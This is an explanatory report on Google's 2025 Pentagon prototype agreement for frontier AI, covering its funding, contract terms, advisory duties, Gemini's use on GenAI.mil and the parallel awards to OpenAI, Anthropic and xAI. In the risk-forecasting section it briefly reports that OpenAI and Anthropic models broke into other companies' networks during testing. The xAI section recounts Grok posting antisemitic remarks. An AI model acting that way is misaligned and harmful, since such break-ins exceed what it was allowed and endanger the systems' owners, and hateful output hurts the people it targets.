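# Google's 2025 Pentagon agreement to prototype frontier AI, worth up to $200 million

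## What did the Pentagon award Google, and what does "up to $200 million" mean?

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced an agreement with Google Public Sector to develop prototypes of frontier AI for national-security work. The Pentagon may spend up to $200 million under the agreement, but it committed just under $2 million at the start. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI received awards of the same size.

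The CDAO dates from 2022, when the Pentagon merged several AI efforts into one office that supplies expertise, services and infrastructure for AI projects across the armed forces. Its future was in some doubt when it made these awards. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported that key posts had been vacant since the change of administration and that there were rumors of cuts or a merger. Google Public Sector is the Google subsidiary that sells to US government bodies, and its customers already included the Navy and the Air Force. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as Google's Gemini. The CDAO's call for proposals that spring, *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area*, defined it as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments.

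*Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), one of the Pentagon's daily lists of its larger contracts, describes Google's agreement HQ0883-25-9-0013 as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" with a value of $200,000,000. Google is to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", working mostly in the Washington area, with an estimated completion date of July 2026. "Fixed amount" means that the government pays set sums for agreed work instead of reimbursing the company's recorded costs.

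The two domains, "warfighting" and "enterprise", cover nearly everything the Pentagon does. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*, a report on OpenAI's award, describes the CDAO's earlier lists of uses for each. The warfighting list includes command and control, logistics, weapons testing and cyber operations, while the enterprise list includes finance, human resources, health records and legal analysis. The contract papers, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, are hardly narrower. According to its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the prototypes are meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

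### How an other transaction agreement works

Most federal buying follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets many of the clauses in government contracts. An other transaction agreement is exempt from most of those rules. Congress authorized the Pentagon to make such agreements for prototypes in section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*.

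The project must be "directly relevant" to making Pentagon personnel more effective or to improving military equipment and systems. The definition of "prototype" extends beyond physical objects to proofs of concept, agile software development and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". Trying out Gemini on military tasks fits the last category well.

If the Pentagon expects a prototype project to cost more than $100 million and up to $500 million, counting all options, the head of the contracting office must determine in writing that the deal meets the statute's conditions and that this type of agreement is "essential to promoting the success of the prototype project". That official cannot delegate the decision. Google's agreement falls in this range if the CDAO treated the $200 million ceiling as the expected cost. The Pentagon must give the congressional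 defense committees 30 days' notice only for prototype deals above $500 million.

The federal record of Google's agreement identifies some of the rules that don't apply to it. HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*, a page on a commercial site that republishes government contract data, lists the agreement as exempt from federal cost accounting standards and shows no requirement for a subcontracting plan. The lawyer Roland Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the ordinary rules also require a defense contractor to keep working while it contests a claim against the government, a duty that commercial contracts seldom impose. The two sides can negotiate that point in an other transaction agreement.

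The Pentagon must still use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable", and the procurement ethics rules still apply. Agreements that provide for more than $5 million in payments must normally let the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, examine the company's records. The statute allows exceptions to this requirement, including a waiver if the contracting office first notifies Congress.

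A prototype deal must also satisfy one of four conditions:

- at least one "nontraditional defense contractor" or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
- every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- at least a third of the cost comes from outside the federal government;
- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the deal.

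Google's agreement rests on the first, since HigherGov lists "Non-Traditional Significant Participation" and no outside funding.

A firm counts as a nontraditional contractor if, for at least a year before the Pentagon sought offers, it performed no Pentagon contract subject to full coverage under the cost accounting standards. A company can therefore sell the military a lot of ordinary commercial technology and still qualify. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4022*, an annotated copy of the statute, describes nontraditional contractors more broadly as "firms not usually doing Defense work". That seems an odd description of Google, which already held a place on a Pentagon cloud contract with a $9 billion ceiling. The record does not name the nontraditional participant, but it shows no subcontracts, so the participant is presumably Google itself.

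The largest advantage for a company may be the chance to get a production contract without a new competition. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give the same company a contract to "produce, sustain, or otherwise implement" the results. The statute requires that the Pentagon used competitive procedures to pick the company for the prototype and that the company completed it successfully. If the follow-on deal is expected to cost more than $100 million, a senior official must also find in writing that awarding it this way is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify the defense committees.

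The statute allows all this even if the original request for proposals never mentioned follow-on work. The Pentagon's procurement regulation is stricter. Under its *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts*, a contracting officer can skip competition only with documents showing that both the solicitation and the prototype agreement provided for a follow-on. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that OpenAI's project "is structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement". Google's award came from the same office a month later, with almost the same official description, so it probably has a similar provision. The statute also sets the thresholds for follow-on deals separately from those for prototypes, so the $200 million does not necessarily limit what Google could earn from work that starts under this agreement.

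### The ceiling and the money

Google's agreement had a ceiling of $200,000,000, which is the most the government may spend under it. At award, the Pentagon obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 from its fiscal 2025 research and development budget, about 1% of the ceiling. It could let the agreement expire without spending any of the other $198,000,002.

So a headline that calls this a "$200 million contract" gives a figure a hundred times what the government had committed. Google's own announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Jim Kelly, 2025), has such a headline, but its first paragraph uses the accurate phrase "$200 million-ceiling contract." Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) also gives the round number in its headline and "valued at up to" in the text.

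Small opening obligations are common in defense contracting, though far from universal. On the same day's list, the Air Force obligated $15,000 on a base-maintenance contract worth up to $464,133,579, while the Army obligated the full $9,972,000 for a building renovation. Google's award is much closer to the first. The AI awards also differ less from the Pentagon's other big technology contracts than Breaking Defense suggested when it covered OpenAI's June award, which had matching terms. Those other contracts have huge advertised totals spread over many years, with only a small percentage guaranteed. The AI awards' 1% is also a small percentage, and the agreements turned out to run longer than the one year that the June notice implied.

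The CDAO's budget plans also suggest modest early spending. In its spring call for frontier AI proposals, the CDAO expected to award about $50 million across multiple contracts in fiscal 2025. The initial obligations to Google and the three other companies total just under $8 million, which would fit within that budget. Their combined ceilings total $800 million, or sixteen times the $50 million.

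The amount the Pentagon has added since is harder to establish. HigherGov's record for Google, last modified on 15 August 2025, shows $2.0 million obligated. It also lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,998 and marks it "100% funded", so the $200 million appears there only in the text of the Pentagon's announcement. That record is too old to show what happened later, but OpenAI's more recent entry gives some indication. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, last modified on 31 March 2026, still shows total obligations of $2.0 million, and the potential value has risen by one dollar since the award. OpenAI had by then signed an amendment for classified work, so one of these agreements can expand without new money appearing in the public record. Google's total may have changed differently, and spending on classified work might not be recorded publicly.

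### Two conflicts in the record

The sources give different end dates for the agreement. The Pentagon's notice estimated completion in July 2026, while HigherGov lists it as running from 15 July 2025 to 14 July 2027. Anthropic's entry on HigherGov has the same mismatch.

The evidence better supports a two-year term. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's case with the Pentagon, treats it as undisputed that Anthropic's parallel award was a two-year agreement. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) gives the same length for OpenAI's deal. OpenAI's record originally had an end date of June 2026, which the Pentagon later moved to June 2027, and this may explain where the earlier date came from. Most likely, July 2026 was the target for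 a first year of work, and the agreements either allowed for a second year or soon gained one. Google's record already showed the 2027 date a month after the award. If so, the agreement was still in force when Google amended its Pentagon contract in April 2026 to allow classified use, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

Sources also disagree about what kind of contract this is. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* described all four awards as indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contracts. Under this common arrangement, an agency first sets the terms and a maximum value, then places orders as needs arise. Washington Technology likewise wrote that the four companies would compete for task orders.

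The Pentagon's notice and the federal record contradict this. Both class Google's award as a prototype other transaction agreement. The notice uses the indefinite-delivery label for several other contracts on the same page, so its omission from Google's entry is probably deliberate. The reference numbers also differ, since the indefinite-delivery contracts on the list have a "D" where Google's has a "9". DefenseScoop itself had correctly called OpenAI's award a prototype agreement in June.

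The mix-up is understandable because Google does hold an indefinite-delivery contract with the Pentagon, the $9 billion cloud deal it shares with other providers. According to AFCEA's *Google Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract*, the Pentagon obligated no money when it awarded that contract and left all funding to individual orders. *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders* (Elisha Gamboa and Elizabeth Nguyen, 2025) announced one such order for Google Public Sector in December 2025. Military spending on Google's cloud services under this contract does not count toward the AI agreement's $200 million.

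### How the CDAO chose Google, and why

HigherGov lists Google's agreement as "competed", under "full & open" competition, through a "program solicitation", which is a published call for proposals. It lists the number of bidders as "Not Applicable", and public records don't show how many companies the CDAO considered or what criteria it used to rank them. The "competed" listing matters because competitive selection is one of the two conditions for awarding a later production contract without a new competition.

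The CDAO's spring call is the obvious candidate for that solicitation. Through Tradewinds, its online marketplace for AI suppliers, the CDAO invited companies to submit five-minute video pitches from 1 May 2025 and promised awards on a rolling basis from the same month. It asked for both "warfighting" and "enterprise management" applications, which is close to the wording of Google's award. OpenAI's award followed in mid-June and Google's in mid-July. This evidence is circumstantial, however, and neither Google nor any of the other three companies appears in *Awarded Solutions*, Tradewinds' list of suppliers that have won contracts through the marketplace. That list omits classified awards and may be incomplete in other ways. In mid-June, an official told reporters that the CDAO would announce deals with other frontier AI companies "in the coming weeks".

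The CDAO has been more open about its reasons. In its announcement, the CDAO (2025) described a "commercial-first approach", in which the Pentagon would adapt models that companies had already built for the general market and bring in those companies' engineers to help apply them. The office wanted to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. It also expected the Pentagon to learn from using the best models and the companies to learn from seeing military problems firsthand. Doug Matty, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this approach would "accelerate the use of advanced AI" in warfighting, intelligence and business systems. The CDAO made the awards under its own contracting authority, which it presented as proof that Pentagon buying could keep pace with the technology.

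These are reasons for working with frontier AI companies in general. The CDAO did not explain in its announcement what Google offered or how its proposal compared with others. It gave the $200 million ceiling but left out the $1,999,998, the type and length of the agreement, and the method of selection. The contract notice of the same day included some of these details. When DefenseScoop later asked whether the office had made any awards under the four deals, a defense official declined to answer directly.

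In September 2026, The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract papers covering the four companies. Many of the pages are heavily redacted. The papers show that the Pentagon added deliverables in later versions of the contracts, but the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The papers therefore don't reveal what the added work is, or whether any of the remaining $198 million is paying for it.

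## What did Google agree to do, and what has the Pentagon used?

Google agreed to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon and to take on advisory duties that its announcement left out. The best-documented Pentagon use of Google's AI since then is Gemini on GenAI.mil, a portal the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for using generative AI in unclassified work. It is not clear that this agreement pays for the Pentagon's use of Gemini there.

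### What Google announced

In Google's post of 14 July 2025, Kelly named three things that the Pentagon "may deploy":

- Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips that Google designs for AI and rents out through its cloud;
- Agentspace, a Google product for building and running AI agents inside an organization;
- all of Google's AI infrastructure in the contiguous United States, meaning its data centers in the 48 adjoining states.

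Kelly called the last of these unique among the Pentagon's cloud suppliers. Cloud companies often serve government customers from separate facilities, known as a "GovCloud", which can have less capacity and receive new services later. Google argues that agencies should instead use its ordinary commercial cloud, with the necessary security approvals. *Reflecting on a year of transformation and mission impact together* (Dahut, 2026) describes this as cloud service "free from any 'GovCloud' constraints". Karen Dahut is the chief executive of Google Public Sector, so this is a sales argument, but it explains why the company listed its data centers.

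Kelly also mentioned two security authorizations for Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that can run on a customer's own premises, including on "air-gapped" equipment with no connection to outside networks. It was already authorized for Top Secret data and had recently been authorized at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud systems that hold Secret data. According to Dahut, the Pentagon could now run Gemini models on Secret data at disconnected sites.

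These approvals came before the award, and Kelly cited them as part of Google's track record. They show that the Pentagon considered the hosting system secure enough for classified data. They don't show that anyone was using Gemini on such data in July 2025, and the new agreement didn't allow it until the April 2026 amendment that Bloomberg Government reported.

Kelly's post lists options that the Pentagon "may deploy", but gives no quantities, dates or military users. It doesn't name Gemini. It also doesn't mention warfighting, which the Pentagon's notice of the same day put first among the areas that the prototypes would serve. Kelly wrote instead of "defense challenges" and of spreading agentic AI across "enterprise systems".

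### The duties in the contract papers

The contract papers that The Intercept obtained are more specific, even with redactions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a group that helped with the lawsuit, has posted them online.

All four agreements contain a section on two-way information sharing. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets built around military uses, briefings on its operations and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies can use this material to apply existing models to military problems and to decide what to develop and release. In return, they brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform, current and likely uses, and where they expect the technology to go.

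This information seems valuable to Google however much the Pentagon spends. A supplier that knows how a customer will test its product and what the customer plans to buy has an advantage over firms that don't. The other three award holders can receive the same kinds of information, so Google's advantage is mostly over companies outside the group.

All four companies also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting frontier AI, so that the technology can "be delivered and scaled to meet the warfighter's needs". Under its agreement, Google is to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy on frontier AI and AI", so it helps shape the plans under which the Pentagon will buy products like its own. Buyers often consult suppliers, and the Pentagon can compare advice from four competitors, which should expose advice that favors one of them. Comparing them is less likely to expose advice that all four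 have an interest in giving, such as to adopt more AI sooner.

All the companies have three more duties. Their engineers and policy experts take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis or operation and decide what they would do. They give presentations at technical meetings. They also carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they try to predict the dangers that future AI models might pose.

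The Intercept attributes two duties to Google by name:

- Google is to brief the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in both classified and unclassified settings.
- Google is to lead several seminars on deploying "responsible AI".

It is unclear how far these set Google apart, because The Intercept presents both as examples of what the companies agreed to do, and the other agreements may contain something similar. Google staff need security clearances to give a classified briefing, whereas running Gemini on classified networks required the 2026 amendment.

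The CDAO said in its announcement that it wanted the companies' "technology and talent", and most of these duties concern the talent. They would also fit the small sum that the Pentagon committed at the start, since briefings and seminars cost far less than supplying software to a whole military. But this is a guess, because The Intercept doesn't report which payments were for which duties. It also doesn't report which of the briefings, seminars and exercises Google has held.

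Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of machine learning at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers show engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The passages that The Intercept quotes from the original agreements support her point about close cooperation better than her description of the systems. The closest they come to that description is a hope, in language common to all four agreements, that the exchange will help refine models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Autonomous systems can include weapons, and nothing in the quoted wording excludes them, but the phrase describes areas of interest and doesn't order a targeting system. The redacted deliverables might show whether the agreements call for one.

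One OpenAI document shows that the government's release was not entirely reliable. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents. The Pentagon's lawyer first confirmed that the disputed OpenAI document was final and signed, then withdrew the confirmation and said it was not the final version. Google did not answer The Intercept's questions about its own contract.

OpenAI's February 2026 amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released Google papers have no such section. This is weak evidence that Google accepted less oversight or has less of it, because OpenAI's amendment covers classified networks and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent Google papers in September 2026.

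### Should AI companies forecast their own risks?

The risk-forecasting duty has drawn the sharpest criticism. The contracts justify it on the grounds that AI companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and know what the next wave of models will look like, so their forecasts should help the Pentagon prepare for those models' dangers and avoid "strategic surprise".

One critic, Heidy Khlaaf, called this claim dubious. Khlaaf used to work on safety engineering at OpenAI and is now the top scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry. She made several objections in her comments to The Intercept:

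- A company that reports on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest.
- The forecasts that AI companies have published so far offer little evidence and favor risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence.
- OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing, which makes them doubtful guides to safety.
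- Letting companies judge risks with "life-or-death consequences" takes a decision away from democratic institutions.

She would rather have independent assessors do the work.

The reason given in the contracts is good but limited. Google knows about its unreleased models before any outsider can test them, so an independent assessor would need Google's help to learn what is coming. The duty also concerns "near-term" models and features, which should leave less room for the remote scenarios that Khlaaf criticizes. Her point about the network break-ins is weaker against Google because her examples come from two other companies.

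The conflict of interest is harder to answer. Google has reasons to understate faults that might lose it work and to exaggerate foreign threats that more AI might counter, and the agreement calls for it to brief the Pentagon on both. The terms that The Intercept quotes require only forecasts from Google, and don't let it decide whether a model is safe to use. So a lot depends on whether the Pentagon has its own people who can check what Google tells it. Khlaaf doubted this as early as 2025, when she criticized the Pentagon for halving its operational testing office, in comments that the AI Now Institute reproduced.

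### Gemini on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The first product on it was Gemini for Government, a version of Google's AI products for public agencies. Dahut said typical tasks included summarizing policy handbooks and drafting emails. GenAI.mil gained Google's tools for building agents in March 2026 and newer Gemini models in April.

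Gemini was the only model on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal for nearly nine months. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. Officials had also planned to include Anthropic's Claude, until the Pentagon fell out with the company over limits on military use. All three models on the portal are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) says ChatGPT arrived after "months of security testing", so Google's long lead may be partly due to approvals it already had. An official told Vincent that the Pentagon wants to avoid depending on a single AI supplier.

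Officials have published several figures for how many people use the portal, and the most quoted one is probably wrong in an important respect. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million "daily users" in June, nearly half of a workforce of 3.5 million. The number came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, who gave it at an event at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Other reports give similar numbers without the word "daily":

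| Date of report | Source | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2026 | Constantin | 1.5 million daily users |
| 20 June 2026 | Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* | 1.5 million workers "now use" it |
| 2 July 2026 | Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* | almost 1.7 million users |
| 24 September 2026 | Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* | more than 2 million users in one week |

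The July figure appears to be a running total of everyone who had used the portal. If so, 1.5 million daily users in June would mean that almost nine in ten people who had ever tried GenAI.mil came back every day, which few office tools achieve. More likely, 1.5 million people had used it by June, or used it from time to time. The September figure of 2 million people is the only one that covers a clear period, and it would be more than half of the workforce.

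Gemini was on the portal from the beginning, so Constantin can't be right that adding it after a slow start with 80,000 users contributed to the growth. Constantin's other explanation, that the Pentagon cleared up confusion about the rules for using AI, is more plausible. Gemini was the only major commercial model on the portal until the end of August, so the June and July figures are a fair measure of how many people had access to Google's AI and tried it. The September figure covers three companies' products, and Graham's headline number does not separate them.

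### How useful is it?

User counts don't show whether AI has improved the work, partly because some people have little choice about using it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who said "I'll use it for anything I can" and had ordered staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in for review. The official conceded that the technology "is not perfect" but wanted staff to learn a new skill.

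Another official in the same article warned the Pentagon not to "oversell" its progress. This official pays for Claude at home and claimed to do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. The complaint was mainly about the software around the models. GenAI.mil had no API, so other software couldn't send requests to its models. It also didn't work inside the official's email, and the official couldn't build agents on it.

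The last complaint is puzzling, because Google's agent tools had been on the portal since March, and a Navy photograph published with the article shows members of the CDAO's GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. The official may have lacked access, or may have meant agents that can act in other programs, which would be hard to build without an API. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate and compares a whole home setup with a whole government one, so it is not a test of Gemini against Claude.

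Some use goes beyond email. Hale reported that Pentagon officials were boasting of using AI to produce reports for Congress, and Constantin's examples of everyday use include job descriptions. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that the task force has also streamlined workflows for two combat units, the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. None of these accounts measures time saved or errors made. The reports to Congress would be a good place to check for both, since language models can produce convincing but false statements and lawmakers rely on such reports to oversee the Pentagon.

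### Is GenAI.mil part of this agreement?

The Pentagon's use of Gemini on its GenAI.mil portal may fall under the 2025 agreement, but the evidence is thin. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, made the 2025 award and chose Gemini for the portal five months later. The three companies now on GenAI.mil each hold one of the 2025 awards, and the fourth award holder was due to join them. Trade press has described the portal as part of the $200 million contract.

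Google's wording is looser. Dahut wrote that the selection for GenAI.mil "builds on" the earlier award, but the phrase appears to mean that one sale followed another. In the same post, she wrote that a cloud deal with the Defense Logistics Agency, which manages military supplies, also "builds on the momentum" of that award. It is hard to see that deal as a prototype project for the CDAO, because it moves another agency's supply-chain systems to Google's cloud.

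No public payment record connects the agreement to the portal. HigherGov describes the agreement only as "Frontier AI Google Prototype", and its entry dates from before the portal opened. The $1,999,998 committed at the start is about 67 cents for each of the 3 million people with access, so that sum alone probably did not pay for the service at anything near a commercial price. The Pentagon may have added money since, or paid through another contract, such as its existing cloud deal with Google.

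GenAI.mil is also open to the entire workforce, which looks more like production than a prototype. The law does count a pilot of commercial technology as a prototype, but the Pentagon would normally need a follow-on contract for production. The Intercept links the 2025 prototypes to the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks and does not mention GenAI.mil in that connection.

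## How did the awards to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI compare, and how were they received?

The four companies signed agreements with almost the same terms, but they differed much more in what they had to offer and in how people reacted. Most of the criticism in 2025 was about xAI, whose chatbot Grok had praised Hitler days before the award, or about whether the Pentagon had tested any of the models. Very little was about Google in particular.

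### The same terms four times

The Pentagon announced OpenAI's award first, in *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), four weeks before its July notice of the other three. The CDAO then named all four companies in its announcement of 14 July, which may be why some reports date every award to that day. Washington Technology did so and also mentioned a "similar contract" for OpenAI in June, which implies that the company had two contracts, but the notices list only one.

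| Company | Contracting entity | Agreement number | Announced | Ceiling | Obligated at award | What the company said it would do or supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | 16 June 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | Prototype AI for administrative work, including health care, acquisition data and cyber defense |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | 14 July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | AI chips, tools for building agents, and use of its US data centers |
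| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | 14 July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | Build prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data, help anticipate hostile uses of AI, and exchange performance data |
| xAI (by elimination) | AIQ Phase LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | 14 July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 | Grok models, custom versions and security-cleared engineers, for government customers in general |

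The last row relies on an inference. Neither the July notice nor HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, the federal record of the agreement with AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco, mentions xAI. But the CDAO announced awards to four companies, and three of the four agreements plainly belong to the other three. AIQ Phase is therefore very likely the entity through which xAI holds its award, though no official document confirms this.

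AIQ Phase's record shows the same two-year term as the other agreements. Anthropic announced its award as a "two-year prototype other transaction agreement", so its agreement, at least, seems to have included the second year from the start.

### What each company brought

Anthropic was already working on classified networks. It said that the data company Palantir had built Claude into military workflows there, and that national security agencies were using Claude Gov, a set of models made for them, on Amazon's cloud. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* lists operational planning and intelligence analysis among Claude Gov's intended uses.

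Anthropic's announcement also most closely matches the contract papers that The Intercept later obtained. Those papers include risk forecasting among the duties, and Anthropic had offered the Pentagon its "advanced risk forecasting capabilities". A careful reader of Anthropic's July 2025 post could have guessed some of the advisory duties that Google's post left out.

OpenAI described its work more narrowly than the Pentagon did. The Pentagon's notice covers "warfighting", but OpenAI (2025) wrote of improving "administrative operations", such as how service members and their families get health care. Of the uses it listed, only cyber defense comes near combat. OpenAI also said that every use had to follow its usage policies. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that these policies prohibit using its models to develop or use weapons. OpenAI writes the policies itself and could change them.

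OpenAI used the award to launch OpenAI for Government, which brought its existing work for the national laboratories, NASA, the Treasury and others under one name. The money mattered little to the company. Breaking Defense calculated that $200 million was 2% of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time, while the amount the Pentagon had actually committed was 0.02%.

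xAI had the least to show. It launched its government business on the day of the award, under the name "Grok for Government", as quoted in Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*. The company has since changed the name in its post to "xAI for Government". xAI (2025) promised models "soon available in classified and other restricted environments", which suggests that they were not there yet. It gave no details of what it would do for the Pentagon. It also announced that any federal agency could now buy its products through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, but that is a separate sales channel and not part of the $200 million award.

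The award added to Google's already large government business, while xAI was entering that business for the first time. Google owned the cloud that its models ran on and had its own approvals for Secret and Top Secret data. Anthropic reached classified networks through Palantir and Amazon. OpenAI had a similar route through Microsoft, whose cloud version of OpenAI's models had approval for the highest classification level, according to Washington Technology. Google was also competing hard on price, and in April 2025 it had agreed to a temporary 71% discount on its Workspace office software for government buyers.

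### The objections to xAI

xAI updated Grok on 7 July 2025. The chatbot then praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted other antisemitic remarks. The Standard's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* noted that the company had apologized only days before the Pentagon announced its award. Grok still seemed to be using the name on the afternoon of the announcement, according to Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at ‘Grok for Government’*.

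Elon Musk's role in government made xAI's award look worse. Musk, who owned xAI, had spent the first months of the year in the White House cutting federal spending, and Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, contrasted this with his company's new contract. However, Musk had since fallen out with President Trump, and Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that Trump had threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. An award made during that quarrel doesn't look like a favor from the president, although the Pentagon may have chosen xAI before the quarrel began.

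The timing of xAI's selection also drew criticism. On 22 July, NBC News reported, citing a former defense employee, that xAI was a late addition to the group. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and longtime critic of Musk, raised the issue in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 10 September, citing the NBC story. Her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025) repeats a former contracting official's remark that the xAI contract "came out of nowhere" after the Pentagon had considered other companies for months.

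Calling xAI "late" may mean less than it seems to. According to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, the letter cited reports that nobody had considered xAI for such a contract before March 2025. The CDAO didn't open its public call for frontier AI proposals until 1 May. If the awards came from that call, xAI was late to some informal talks but in time for the competition. The other companies would still have had a head start, which raises a separate question about how open the competition was.

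Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, what work xAI would do, how its contract differed from the other three, and who would be accountable for any failures. She also warned that nothing indicated any limit on how Musk could use data that xAI might collect, and that the Pentagon could find it hard to switch to another supplier.

Public records show no sign that xAI got better terms. The AIQ Phase agreement has the same ceiling, opening payment and length as Google's, and The Intercept's papers show that all four companies took on the same core duties. The records don't explain why the CDAO picked xAI, and the released papers are too heavily redacted to rule out a problem with data. The worry about switching suppliers is the weakest, because the Pentagon had signed with three competitors at the same time.

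The Pentagon gave no public reply to any of this. According to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*, a spokesperson said only that the department answers members of Congress directly, and xAI did not respond to the publication.

### Complaints about bias

In *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies*, the libertarian magazine Reason objected to the values built into the models. It disliked Claude's constitution, the written principles that Anthropic uses in training, because they draw partly on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and include considering non-Western perspectives. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the magazine that xAI was the bigger problem because it had published so little about the principles that guide Grok.

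This criticism was about the public versions of the models. Reason acknowledged that Anthropic's government models have looser guardrails and that Anthropic had not published the principles behind them, so the public constitution may be a poor guide to what the Pentagon gets.

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, thought it "highly unlikely" that such settings would endanger national security. He inferred from the four equal awards that the Pentagon would compare the models and stop using any that did badly. Parallel awards make that possible, but a comparison only shows which model is best, and all four could still be unfit for a given job.

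### Had anyone tested the models?

DefenseScoop asked the CDAO what it had done before the awards to check that the models were safe for military use. A defense official replied that the Pentagon would assess "both the opportunities and risks" of the models as part of the prototyping. The official said the office was following "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle" and declined to say more.

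Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who later criticized the companies' risk forecasting, argued that the awards had come too fast for proper testing. If the awards came from the May call, the CDAO made OpenAI's less than seven weeks after the call and the others less than eleven weeks after it, which gives her argument some support. She also said that the four models' published results would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military systems, and that commercial models are riskier than ones built for military use.

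The Pentagon had already studied generative AI before it made these awards. The CDAO set up Task Force Lima in 2023, and after almost 18 months the task force effectively approved the technology, with extensive safeguards. Its work ended in December 2024, so it can't have covered later models such as Grok 4. Not everyone in the military was persuaded. According to Breaking Defense, the Marine Corps told its people in late 2024 to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use."

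Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, took a position between Khlaaf's and the Pentagon's. He was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon later merged into the CDAO. He thought the official had missed an easy chance to say that the office would work with the companies on testing. He fully supported experimenting, but said that operational use requires confidence in a model, which comes from the companies' test results and the government's ability to run its own tests.

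Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because the government could do much more with those than with ordinary access. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. The company cited an international certification for managing AI and good scores on public leaderboards, but gave no details about any testing for the Pentagon. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond.

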